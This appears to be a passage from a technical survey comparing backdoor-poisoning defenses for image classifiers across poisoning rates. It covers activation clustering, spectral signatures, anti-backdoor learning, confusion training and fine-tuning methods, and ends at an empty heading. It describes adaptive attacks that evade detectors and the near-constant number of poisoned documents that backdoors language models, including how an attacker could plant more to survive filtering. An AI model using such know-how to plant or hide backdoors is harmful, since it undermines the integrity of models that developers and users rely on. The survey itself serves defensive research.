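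Average ASR rises with the poisoning rate for most defenses even when the set of attacks stays the same. It rises for nine of the eleven defenses between 0.5% and 1%, where all five attacks are present, and for nine between 5% and 20%, where the same four are present. The three large drops, for CBD, NAD and PDB, all occur between 1% and 5%, where the fifth attack drops out of the average. The general rise that Abad and colleagues describe is therefore real in their data, and the clearest exceptions to it are partly due to the missing attack.

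### Stronger attacks or weaker defenses?

The remaining ASR can rise even if a defense works as well as before. If an attack succeeds 50% of the time at a 0.5% poisoning rate and 100% of the time at 20%, ASR will double under a defense that does nothing.

Several attacks in Abad and colleagues' experiments were weak even without a defense. On the three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, undefended ASR averaged 34% to 48% for WaNet and 37% to 51% for Blended, compared with 97% or more for BadNets. These averages cover all the poisoning rates, so they don't show how strong each attack was at each rate.

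BadExpert can serve as a rough substitute. It tries to recognize triggered inputs, but Abad and colleagues found that it hardly reduced ASR, and its clean accuracy is close to that of an undefended model. Its ASR rises from 66.8% at 0.5% to 98.7% at 20%, which probably reflects how much stronger the attacks became. Dividing the other defenses' ASR by BadExpert's gives an idea of how much of each attack survived:

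| Defense | Share of the attack left at 0.5% | Share left at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 12% | 69% |
| Spectral Signatures | 62% | 97% |
| Incompatibility clustering | 84% | 96% |
| I-BAU | 37% | 27% |
| PDB | 51% | 21% |

On this estimate, Metasift and Spectral Signatures get worse as the poisoning rate rises. Incompatibility clustering removes little at every rate, so most of the rise in its ASR comes from stronger attacks. I-BAU improves modestly, because its ASR stays nearly constant while the attacks get stronger. That result fits Wu and colleagues' conclusion better than Abad and colleagues' own. PDB also improves, although the loss of Narcissus affects its figures.

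A benchmark could avoid this guesswork by reporting the undefended ASR at each rate next to the defended one. Abad and colleagues found that many papers don't report undefended ASR at all.

### Different defenses

The two research groups that disagree most about whether the poisoning rate matters tested mostly different kinds of defense. All 16 methods that Dunnett and colleagues tested purify a model after it has been trained. In Abad and colleagues' table, the steepest rises are for methods that sort the training data or try to recognize triggered inputs.

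A good part of the disagreement disappears when the same methods are compared. NAD and I-BAU appear in both Abad and colleagues' table and Dunnett and colleagues' study. Across rates with the same set of attacks in the table, NAD's average changes by at most 4.5 points and I-BAU's by 0.3, which agrees with Dunnett and colleagues' finding that the rate matters little for these two methods. Spectral Signatures appears in both Abad and colleagues' table and *BackdoorBench*, and ASR against it generally rises with the rate in both.

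This can't explain why Dunnett and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues, since both tested FT, FP, NAD and NC.

### Pooled results and different ranges

Pooling is a more likely reason for that disagreement. For most defenses, Dunnett and colleagues' distribution at each rate combines 2,880 runs, covering eight attacks, three datasets, four architectures, three amounts of clean data and ten repeats. Opposite trends can cancel out when these runs are pooled. If a defense's ASR fell from 80% to 10% between two rates in half of the settings and rose from 10% to 80% in the other half, the distributions at those rates would be identical, even though ASR changed by 70 percentage points in every setting.

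Wu and colleagues found some evidence of opposite trends when they repeated their poisoning-rate analysis on other architectures. When they used NAD against BadNets, ASR kept rising with the rate on DenseNet-161 but rose and then fell on VGG-19 and MobileNetV3-Large. Such differences may cancel out in Dunnett and colleagues' data, but this is an inference, because their comparison by rate doesn't separate the architectures.

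The choice of attacks probably also matters. Wu and colleagues' most detailed examples use LC and SIG. Dunnett and colleagues did not include LC, and SIG was one of their eight attacks. They count 288 attack scenarios, which equals eight attacks times three datasets, four architectures and three rates. That count includes SIG at 5% and 10% on Tiny ImageNet, where a single target class holds only 0.5% of the images. Unless they changed the attack for that dataset, the training data must have contained much less poison than the nominal rate, which would make the rate seem less important than it is. The first edition of *BackdoorBench* by Wu and colleagues has the same problem, because its total of 8,000 pairs is also correct only if every attack ran at every rate on every dataset.

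The benchmarks also tested different ranges of rates. Dunnett and colleagues tested nothing below 1%, so they could not have seen any change there. In Min and colleagues' tests, the ranking against LC was fairly stable between 5% and 1% but broke down between 1% and 0.5%. The range can't be the whole explanation, though, because many of the sharp drops that Wu and colleagues discuss occur between 5% and 10%, and Dunnett and colleagues tested both of those rates.

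### The effect of the rate depends on the dataset

Metasift's ASR on CIFAR-100 rises from 8% to 68% as the poisoning rate goes from 0.5% to 20%. On ImageNet-1K, Abad and colleagues found that the poisoning rate made almost no difference, with ASR never exceeding 1.4% and clean accuracy staying at about 71%. The ImageNet averages leave out attacks that failed there even without a defense, such as Narcissus and AdvDoor, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.

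In other ImageNet averages, ASR most likely shows how many ruined models give the attacker's target class for every image, and has little to do with whether the backdoor survived. After ABL, the average ASR was 0% at the two lowest poisoning rates, 33% at 5% and 100% at 20%, but clean accuracy was at most 0.2% at all four. With 1,000 classes, that is what a model would score if it gave the same answer to every image. Such a model has an ASR of 100% if that answer is the target class and 0% otherwise. NAD's average ASRs of 43% to 50%, with a clean accuracy of 0.1%, probably have the same cause.

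### What researchers usually test

Most papers that introduce a defense cover far fewer conditions than these benchmarks. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers, which typically used three datasets and one to five attacks. BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks, and the top five all dated from 2021 or earlier. Most attacks changed the labels and used visible triggers, while clean-label attacks were rare. Around 73% of the defenses were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. About 58% of the proposed defenses were tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and tries to get around it.

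The range of poisoning rates was narrow too. Only 10% of the papers tested a rate of 20%, and only 5% tested 0.5%, while 1% and 5% were the usual rates. ANP fell from first to last among six defenses at a rate of 0.5%, against a clean-label attack. A researcher who followed the usual practice of testing BadNets and Blended at 1% and 5% would not have seen this drop.

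## Defenses that separate poisoned samples from clean ones

In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, attack success rose most steeply with the poisoning rate for defenses that separate poisoned training samples or inputs from clean ones. When a defense filters training data, the number of poisoned samples affects both how easy they are to detect and how many the defense misses.

### Activation clustering

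A backdoored network can reach the same answer in two ways. It classifies an ordinary bird as "bird" because of features such as wings, and a truck with the trigger as "bird" because of the trigger. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked for this difference in the activations of the last hidden layer. Activation clustering (AC) has four steps:

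1. Train a network on the untrusted data in the usual way.
2. Run every training example through it, record the activations and group them by class.
3. Compress the activations to a few dimensions and split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centers.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the last step is to test whether one of them is poison. The simplest test compares their sizes. In the experiments by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, clean classes split roughly in half, while in poisoned classes the poison almost always formed its own cluster. Another test measures how well two clusters fit the points. A third, slower test retrains the network without the suspect cluster, then uses the retrained network to classify that cluster's images. If it classifies most of them as trucks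 despite their "bird" labels, the cluster is poison.

All three tests require k-means to put the poison in its own cluster, which is harder when there is little of it. K-means looks for the split that most reduces the squared distances between points and their centers. Suppose the poison makes up a share ε of the class and lies at a distance Δ from the clean examples. Splitting it off reduces the average squared distance by ε(1 − ε)Δ². Cutting a bell-shaped clean group down the middle reduces it by about 0.64σ², where σ is the group's standard deviation. Leaving aside the compression step, k-means will therefore isolate the poison only if

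ε(1 − ε)Δ² > 0.64σ².

The poison has to lie about 3 standard deviations away if it makes up 9% of the class, and about 8 if it makes up 1%.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start in the same way, by training a network on the untrusted data and collecting its internal representation of each example. For each class, the defender then finds the direction v in which the representations are most spread out. Each example gets an outlier score, the square of its distance from the class average along v:

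score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².

Here R(x) is the representation of x and R̄ is the class average. If the defender expects at most n poisoned examples, they remove the 1.5n examples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the two groups are far enough apart. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples in a class, σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half. If

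‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cutoff along v leaves less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side.

The required distance is √(6/ε) standard deviations, where ε is the poisoned share, so making that share 100 times smaller makes the required distance ten times as large. One reason is that a small group adds little to the total spread, so the direction of greatest spread may have nothing to do with the backdoor. The cutoff must also be stricter, since with 1% poison it can put no more than 1% of the clean examples on the wrong side.

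The table applies the condition to a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 whose poisoned images all come from outside the target class.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Share of the target class (ε) | Gap that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.0% | 24.6σ |
| 0.5% | 250 | 4.8% | 11.2σ |
| 1% | 500 | 9.1% | 8.1σ |
| 5% | 2,500 | 33.3% | 4.2σ |
| 10% | 5,000 | 50% | no guarantee |

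Smaller gaps can be enough in practice, because the proof also covers distributions with very heavy tails. In a bell curve, 1% of the mass lies more than 2.6 standard deviations from the center, while the proof allows for 1% lying as far as 10 standard deviations away. Even with bell curves, though, the poison must add enough spread to determine v.

Tran and colleagues tested triggers as small as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Without a defense, an attack with 250 poisoned images succeeded more than 90% of the time. Spectral signatures removed many and often all of the poisoned images, and the retrained models misclassified triggered images about as rarely as clean models did. Poisoned and clean images separated clearly along v but overlapped heavily when compared only by the lengths of their representation vectors. However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible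 Defences* (2021) gives the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as an example of poor separation.

### When poison outnumbers clean examples

These methods also fail when too much of a class is poisoned. Suppose a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and the averages of the poisoned and clean groups are Δ apart. Along the line between those averages, poisoned examples lie about (1 − ε)Δ from the class average and clean ones about εΔ. Once ε passes one half, the clean examples are farther out, and spectral signatures remove them first. AC also fails past one half if the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison.

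Dirty-label poison makes up half of the target class at a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, but at only 1% on CIFAR-100, where each class has 500 images. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, it therefore made up at least half of the class at every rate except 0.5%. This probably explains much of the steep rise in attack success rate (ASR) after the spectral signatures defense.

The same effect may explain some odd results in Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023), *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. Against Input-Aware at a 0.3% rate, AC found none of the poison on CIFAR-10 but 87% of it on the traffic signs of GTSRB. The poison made up about 3% of the target class on CIFAR-10 but would be about 11% of an average GTSRB class, which is much smaller. Against WaNet at 5%, AC instead found 95% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and none on GTSRB, where the 1,960 poisoned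 images would outnumber the clean images of an average class two to one. The datasets differ in other ways, so class size may be only part of the explanation.

### Anti-backdoor learning

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) identifies suspected poison by how quickly the network learns each example. The defender trains for a few epochs while keeping the average loss (the training error) from falling below a floor, then isolates a fixed number of the examples with the lowest losses, which are those the network fit unusually quickly. In a second phase, the defender trains the model to increase its loss on the isolated examples until it unlearns the link between the trigger and the target.

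Wu and colleagues tracked these losses on CIFAR-10. Under most settings of the Blended and SIG attacks, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and it fell even faster when the poisoning rate was higher or the trigger was stronger. All poisoned images push the network toward the same class, so their effects on the weights add up. But at a 0.1% poisoning rate, the poisoned images are too few to dominate training.

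BadNets was an exception, because its poisoned examples were slower to learn than clean ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that randomly cropping and shifting the training images often removes the small patch. Yet ABL cut the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to 0% in *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and to 8% in Qi and colleagues' tests. Whether ABL's central assumption holds may therefore depend on how the model is trained as well as on the attack.

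Pu and colleagues kept ABL's settings and the 5% poisoning rate fixed and changed only the dataset. Against Blended, ABL left an ASR of 79% on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, but only 6% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, ASR was 89% after ABL, compared with 51% without any defense. They argue that a network learns some backdoors too late. If it hasn't learned the trigger when ABL isolates suspicious samples, the defender ends up unlearning clean examples.

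ABL also requires the defender to choose how many examples to isolate without knowing how many are poisoned. Qi and colleagues isolated only 50 images on CIFAR-10 because most of their attacks used just 150 poisoned images. If they had isolated 500, as Wu and colleagues did, at least 350 would have been clean in those attacks.

### What a detector misses and what it wrongly flags

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the poisoned images in a dataset of 50,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

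| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images caught | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45 | 5 | 500 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 225 | 25 | 498 | 31% |
| 1% | 450 | 50 | 495 | 48% |
| 5% | 2,250 | 250 | 475 | 83% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 500 | 450 | 91% |

At a 0.1% poisoning rate, eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms, but only five poisoned images go undetected. At 10%, the flags are very reliable, but 500 poisoned images go undetected, as many as the attacker used in the 1% BadNets attack on the bird class.

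Whether false alarms or missed poison matter more depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. A defender who discards them can tolerate false alarms, since 500 clean images are only 1% of the dataset, but has to catch nearly all the poison. ABL unlearns the flagged images instead. It needs only a few hundred poisoned images for this, so it can miss thousands more, but if most of the flagged images are clean, unlearning them damages the model and leaves the backdoor in place.

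For a defender who discards suspects, the detection rate has to rise with the amount of poison. If an attack fails when at most m poisoned images remain, the defender must catch a share of at least

1 − m / (number of poisoned images).

With m = 30, that is 40% at a 0.1% poisoning rate, 94% at 1% and 99.4% at 10%.

The value of m depends on the attack. Qi and colleagues' detection rates give a rough estimate for attacks with 150 poisoned images. The detector SPECTRE missed about 33 images against Adaptive-Patch, a patch-based relative of Adaptive-Blend, and the retrained model had an ASR of 1%. Another detector, which looks for unusual frequencies in the images, missed about 52, and ASR stayed at 98.5%. Against Blended, about 14 missed images were enough for an ASR of 34%.

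Wu and colleagues found evidence of both problems on CIFAR-10. As the poisoning rate increased from 0.1% to 10%, ASR mostly rose for models defended with AC, spectral signatures, D-BR, D-ST or DBD. D-BR and D-ST pick out images whose representations change strongly when the defender rotates or otherwise transforms them. DBD first learns image features without using the labels, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise in ASR to filters missing more poison when there is more of it, but ASR also rose without any defense.

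ABL shows the opposite pattern. When Wu and colleagues tested it against the clean-label attack LC at a 5% poisoning rate, none of the 500 images it isolated were poisoned. At 10%, all 500 were. A random draw at 5% would have included about 25 poisoned images, so ABL did worse than chance at that rate. LC makes its images hard to recognize, which may be why the network was slow to fit them. The higher rate alone may not explain the change at 10%, because LC then poisons the entire target class.

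Real detectors also don't have fixed error rates. Qi and colleagues ran spectral signatures with the number of poisoned images known and removed 1.5 times that number from every class, up to half the class. The defender doesn't know which class is the target, so each extra poisoned image leads to the removal of 15 images across CIFAR-10's ten classes until the limit applies. This wrongly removed about 4% of the clean images at a 0.3% poisoning rate, 29% at 2% and 48% at 5%. At the 5% rate, clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4%.

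### Attacks that remove the separation

AC and spectral signatures both assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples occupy different regions of the network's internal representation. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces two attacks designed to break this assumption, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. In both, the attacker adds the trigger to some extra images but leaves their labels correct. Because the trigger alone doesn't determine the label, the network has to combine it with other features of the image. This makes the trigger less dominant in the representation and brings the poisoned images closer to the clean ones.

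In their paper on proactive detection, Qi and colleagues compare detectors, including their own method, confusion training. The table gives the percentage of poisoned samples each detector found on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. SCAn and SPECTRE refine the clustering approach with more careful statistics.

| Attack and poisoning rate | AC | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
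|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 0.3% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended, 0.3% | 65.6 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 100 | 100 |
| LC, 0.3% | 0 | 58.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SIG, 2% | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| WaNet, 5% | 94.8 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 96.5 |
| Adaptive-Patch, 0.3% | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 77.8 | 96.0 |
| Adaptive-Blend, 0.3% | 0 | 51.6 | 0 | 90.2 | 96.2 |

SCAn detected 93% of the poisoned samples from Blended but none from Adaptive-Blend at the same poisoning rate. SPECTRE did much better on CIFAR-10, but on GTSRB it detected no poisoned samples from either adaptive attack.

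AC's rank changes even without the adaptive attacks. Among the four older detectors, it ranks first against WaNet, by more than six points, and last against LC and Blended. Apart from BadNets, its two best results are at the two highest poisoning rates in the table, which fits the argument that k-means needs a sizable group of poisoned samples. But Qi and colleagues used the lowest rate at which each attack still worked, so attack and rate change together, and we can't tell from the table which of them changed AC's rank.

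Making poisoned samples harder to separate from clean ones also makes the attack less effective. Without a defense, Adaptive-Blend had an ASR of 85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.5% for Blended, and Adaptive-Patch reached only 53% on GTSRB. How easily the samples can be separated also depends on the network the defender uses. Adaptive-Blend images stood out much more clearly in a standard ResNet-18 than in a ResNet-20 with about a fortieth as many parameters.

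The number of correctly labeled trigger images may matter as much as the poisoning rate. Pu and colleagues tested Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, with one correctly labeled trigger image for every five poisoned ones. Unlearning the images that SCAn flagged reduced ASR to 0.2% or less for both attacks. Qi and colleagues used at least one correctly labeled trigger image for every poisoned one, and SCAn detected nothing. Anyone comparing detectors on Adaptive-Blend therefore needs to know both the poisoning rate and this ratio.

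Attackers can also prevent separation by giving poisoned images internal representations similar to those of the target class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures under favorable conditions. The defender knew which class was poisoned, 100 of its roughly 800 images were poisoned, and the method could flag 135. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, although flagging 135 at random would have found around 15. A large share of poisoned images doesn't help this method if the poisoned and clean groups have nearly the same average representation.

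### Training a model to expose the poison

Most detectors examine a network that the defender trained normally, and the attacker can plan for that. Qi and colleagues argue that defenders should change the training, because attackers can't control it once they have handed over the data. Their method, confusion training, ruins the network's ability to classify ordinary images and then checks which training examples it still classifies correctly.

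The defender starts with a network trained on the poisoned data and a small set of clean images. At each further training step, the network gets one batch from the poisoned dataset and one batch of clean images with random wrong labels. The second batch has 19 times the weight:

loss = [loss(poisoned dataset) + 19 × loss(mislabeled clean images)] / 20.

The wrong labels change at every step, so the network can't memorize them, and training on them destroys the link between what an image shows and its label. The link between the trigger and the target class survives because the mislabeled images don't contain the trigger. The defender then flags the training examples whose labels the network still predicts, but only in classes that seem to contain two distinct groups.

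Confusion training also deals directly with low poisoning rates. The defender repeats the procedure six times, each time keeping only the examples with the lowest loss, until the last round uses 1% of the dataset. In CIFAR-10, 150 poisoned images make up 0.3% of the dataset at the start and, if all of them are kept, 30% of the 500 images in the last round.

The method found at least 94% of the poison from every attack on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and ASR after retraining was always below 4%. When Qi and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 10%, it found nearly all the poison for most attacks. Detection dropped somewhat at 0.1% for SIG, Input-Aware and both adaptive attacks, and at high rates for Adaptive-Patch. On ImageNet-1K, at a 1% rate, it found over 99% of the poison from three simpler attacks and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the clean images.

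Most of the images it flags can still be clean. Against Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10, it flagged 144 poisoned images and about 1,700 clean ones, or 3.5% of the clean images. Discarding all the flagged images lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 94.0% to 92.8%.

Confusion training needs some clean images, but they don't have to be labeled. Qi and colleagues used 2,000 by default. With 250, confusion training found 84% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, and the share of clean images it wrongly flagged against Adaptive-Blend rose to 21%. It also often failed when they used VGG16 or DenseNet121 instead of ResNet-18, and it took about twice as long as spectral signatures.

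MeCa, a method from Pu and colleagues, applies the same idea without any clean data. It slightly perturbs each training image and measures how much the network's prediction changes. Predictions for poisoned images tend to change less, so the defender treats the images whose predictions change most as clean and makes the network unlearn them. After several rounds the network recognizes little except the trigger, and the images it misclassifies become the clean training set.

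MeCa reduced ASR to 2.6% or less in all 32 tests at a 5% poisoning rate, and to 0% at 10%, 15% and 20%. Pu and colleagues tested no nonzero rate below 5%, and their mathematical argument covers the case where poisoned examples become as numerous as clean ones. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how MeCa would rank at 0.1% or 0.5%.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to adapt the older methods to new kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models trained on program code. All the attacks in that study reached 100% success, even at a 1% poisoning rate.

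*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a detector that examines inputs while the model is in use. It relies on the model's loss instead of its internal activations, because attackers can learn to imitate normal activations. The defender makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and records how the loss changes, both on the new input and on a small set of trusted examples. If the model handles the new input normally, the loss on that input should rise and fall with the loss on some of the trusted examples. An input with a trigger depends on different weights, so the correlation is weaker.

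At a 5% poisoning rate, the detector had an average defense effectiveness rating (DER) of 0.93 on image models across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also worked on language models in which attackers had disguised the backdoor's activations.

This approach compares each input with trusted data, so it doesn't need poisoned examples to form a cluster. The poisoning rate can still affect how strongly the model learns the backdoor. False alarms also remain a problem. If one input in 10,000 carried a trigger, fewer than 1% of the inputs flagged by a detector with the error rates in the earlier example would contain one.

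### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Separation methods for language models may have to work at much lower poisoning rates than any of these. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the training text grew from 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the smallest models to 260 billion for the largest. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably.

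If an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the required poisoning rate falls as the dataset grows. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the smallest dataset has 6 million documents and the largest has 260 million, so 250 poisoned documents make up about 0.004% of the smallest and 0.0001% of the largest. The lowest rate in *BackdoorBench*, 0.1%, is about 1,000 times the rate in the largest dataset.

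A detector that caught 90% of the poison and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean documents would flag 2.6 million documents in the larger dataset to find 225 poisoned ones. No one could review them by hand, but discarding them would remove only 1% of the text. The 25 poisoned documents left would probably be too few for the attack to work. The attacker could respond by planting 2,500 documents, only 0.001% of the dataset, which would leave 250 after filtering.

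Catching 90% in the first place is harder. Tran and colleagues' condition guarantees separation at a gap of about 8σ when the poisoned share is 9%. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 million, the gap would have to be about 2,500σ. Sorting documents into smaller groups would raise the poisoned share within a group, as sorting images by class does, but ordinary training text has no class labels. Repeated filtering, as in confusion training, could also raise the share, but Qi and colleagues tested confusion training only down to a poisoned share of 0.1%.

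## Defenses that fine-tune the model on clean data

A defender who has only a trained model and a few clean images can't filter the training data, but can fine-tune the model on those images. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning doesn't directly penalize the model for responding to it. The backdoor disappears only if fine-tuning happens to move the weights that carry it far enough.

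### Four ways to fine-tune

An image classifier has two parts. A feature extractor φ, with weights θ, turns an image x into a list of numbers, its features. A last linear layer, with weights w, turns the features into a score for each class:

f(x) = wᵀφ(θ; x).

Plain fine-tuning (FT) trains both the feature extractor and the last layer on the clean images with the usual classification loss. Linear probing (LP) retrains only the last layer.

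**Neural attention distillation (NAD)** has two stages. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model, which becomes the teacher. The defender then fine-tunes the original model, the student, with an extra loss that pulls its activity toward the teacher's. At a given layer, the defender adds up the activations fᵢ across all channels,

A(x) = Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|ᵖ, with p > 1,

to get a map of the image regions to which the layer responds. The extra loss is the distance between the two models' maps after scaling both to the same length. Dunnett and colleagues point out a weakness: the teacher also starts out with the backdoor, and it may still have it after fine-tuning. The weight of the extra loss is also hard to set. Wu and colleagues found that a large weight cost a lot of clean accuracy, while a small one left the Blended attack in place.

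**FT-SAM** comes from Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. Plain fine-tuning lowers the loss L at the current weights, whereas FT-SAM lowers the worst loss in their neighborhood. With W for all the weights of the model, it solves

min over W, max over ε, of L(W + ε), subject to ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ,

where T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values and ρ sets the size of the neighborhood. Each training step has four parts:

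1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of clean images.
2. Shift the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, with larger shifts for larger weights.
3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights.
4. Apply this second gradient to the original weights.

FT-SAM shifts large weights more than small ones because Zhu and colleagues found that the neurons most sensitive to the trigger tend to have large weights. On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, FT-SAM left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.5% over ten attacks, compared with 23.7% for NAD and 38.8% for plain fine-tuning. Their plots of the link between large weights and trigger sensitivity come from models with 5% poisoning, so the link may be weaker at lower rates.

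### Success at 10%, failure at 1%

Min and colleagues tested LP and plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They used 1,000 clean images held out from the training set, tried three learning rates for each method, and focused on settings that kept clean accuracy near 92%.

At poisoning rates of 10% and above, LP brought the ASR of BadNets, Blended and SSBA below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Against the clean-label attack LC, it did so at a rate of only 5%. LC may have a lower threshold because all its poison comes from the target class, so a 5% rate alters half of that class. Plain fine-tuning also worked at these rates, though slightly less well.

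At lower poisoning rates, both methods mostly failed. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, at a 1% poisoning rate. It includes FT-init and FE-tuning, the two variants that reset the last layer.

| Attack | No defense | LP | Plain FT | FT-init | FE-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 99.83 | 16.72 | 3.18 |
| Blended | 98.12 | 98.98 | 82.36 | 61.23 | 8.50 |
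| SSBA | 79.54 | 82.39 | 30.16 | 21.04 | 5.58 |
| LC | 99.16 | 99.98 | 94.83 | 89.86 | 64.97 |

LP did not lower ASR in any of these tests or in the four at 0.5%. Plain fine-tuning substantially lowered ASR only against SSBA, which was already the weakest attack.

Against LC, LP therefore does better than FE-tuning at a 5% poisoning rate but worse at 0.5%. At 5%, LP left an ASR below 5% and FE-tuning left 36%. At 0.5%, LP left 100% and FE-tuning about 22%. Each figure comes from a single run, but noise alone is unlikely to explain gaps of at least 30 points in opposite directions.

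### Tangled features

Min and colleagues attribute the failure to how the network represents triggered images. They used t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions, to plot the features of clean and triggered test images for the Blended attack. The triggered images formed a separate group from the clean images of the target class at a 10% poisoning rate, but were mixed with them at 1%.

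If a truck image with the trigger and an ordinary bird image have almost the same features, any last layer that classifies the bird correctly will also classify the truck as a bird. Linear probing (LP) can't fix this because it doesn't change the features. Plain fine-tuning could change them, but the plots show hardly any change.

FE-tuning and FT-init test this idea. Both randomly re-initialize the last layer, which breaks the old link between features and classes. FE-tuning then freezes that layer, so only the feature extractor can adapt. FT-init trains the last layer as well, so the features need to change less. This fits the plots at a 1% poisoning rate, where triggered images separated from the target class after FE-tuning but stayed mixed with it after FT-init. Over the eight tests at 1% and 0.5%, the average ASR was 15% after FE-tuning, 53% after FT-init and 74% after plain fine-tuning.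 FE-tuning also had the lowest clean accuracy, averaging 91.8%, compared with 94.7% before any defense.

The gain from FE-tuning doesn't carry over to every dataset. Against Blended at a 1% poisoning rate, it left an ASR of 8.5% on CIFAR-10 but 88.7% on GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset. On GTSRB, the ASR under both FE-tuning and FT-init also rose again during tuning, so the backdoor was returning while the model trained on clean images.

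The plots are weak evidence because they cover a single attack at two rates, and distances between groups in a t-SNE map can mislead. Tangled features explain why LP can't succeed at 1%, but the argument doesn't explain why LP succeeds at 10%, where the features are separate. Separation only means that some last layer could ignore the trigger and still classify clean images well. The clean images contain no trigger, so they don't directly push the training toward such a layer.

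Zhu and colleagues found that separation was not enough for fine-tuning to remove a Blended backdoor at a 10% poisoning rate. After fine-tuning, the triggered images still formed their own cluster, but ASR was 82%. They took the cluster as a sign that the backdoor had survived, whereas Min and colleagues took a separate group of triggered images as a sign that the backdoor could be removed.

### A model that already fits the clean images

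Zhu and colleagues proposed instead that fine-tuning fails when the model has nothing left to learn from the clean images, an explanation Wu and colleagues later developed. In standard training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is the predicted probability of that class minus 1. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, the gradient is −0.4. At a probability of 0.999, the gradient is only −0.001, so the weights barely change.

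To check this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same Blended model for 100 epochs on 2,500 clean images. In the last convolutional layer, the sizes of the weights hardly changed for most of the 512 neurons. The gradients were small throughout, and no larger for the neurons most sensitive to the trigger.

Wu and colleagues compared the LC attack at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. Before the defense, the model classified 99% of the clean tuning images correctly at the 5% rate, but only 92% at 10%. Fine-tuning changed the neurons' response to triggered images much more at 10%. They concluded that a high poisoning rate makes the model fit clean data less well, so fine-tuning can change the weights more.

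This comparison has a confound: at 10%, LC leaves the model no ordinary images of the target class to train on. That alone could produce the 92%. The target class makes up about a tenth of the tuning images. A model that gets 99% of the other nine classes right and misses 70% of the target class scores

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 30% = 92%.

Zhu and colleagues' results at the same rate support this. Before any defense, accuracy on clean test images was 84.6% for LC and 84.5% for SIG, the other clean-label attack that poisons the whole class, compared with 91.8% to 94.0% for the dirty-label attacks. The difference is roughly what a model would lose by failing on one class in ten. Plain fine-tuning taught the model the missing class, which raised accuracy to about 90% for both clean-label attacks. It also largely removed the backdoor in the process, and ASR fell to 11% for LC and 6% for SIG.

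The confound undermines the inference that a high poisoning rate leads to a poor fit, but not the idea that a poor fit helps fine-tuning. A dirty-label attack at a 10% poisoning rate leaves most of the target class unaltered. In Zhu and colleagues' tests at that rate, plain fine-tuning still left an ASR of 82% for Blended and 90% for SSBA. A good fit doesn't always protect the backdoor, though, since fine-tuning cut the ASR of BadNets and WaNet to below 2%.

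### Which explanation fits the evidence

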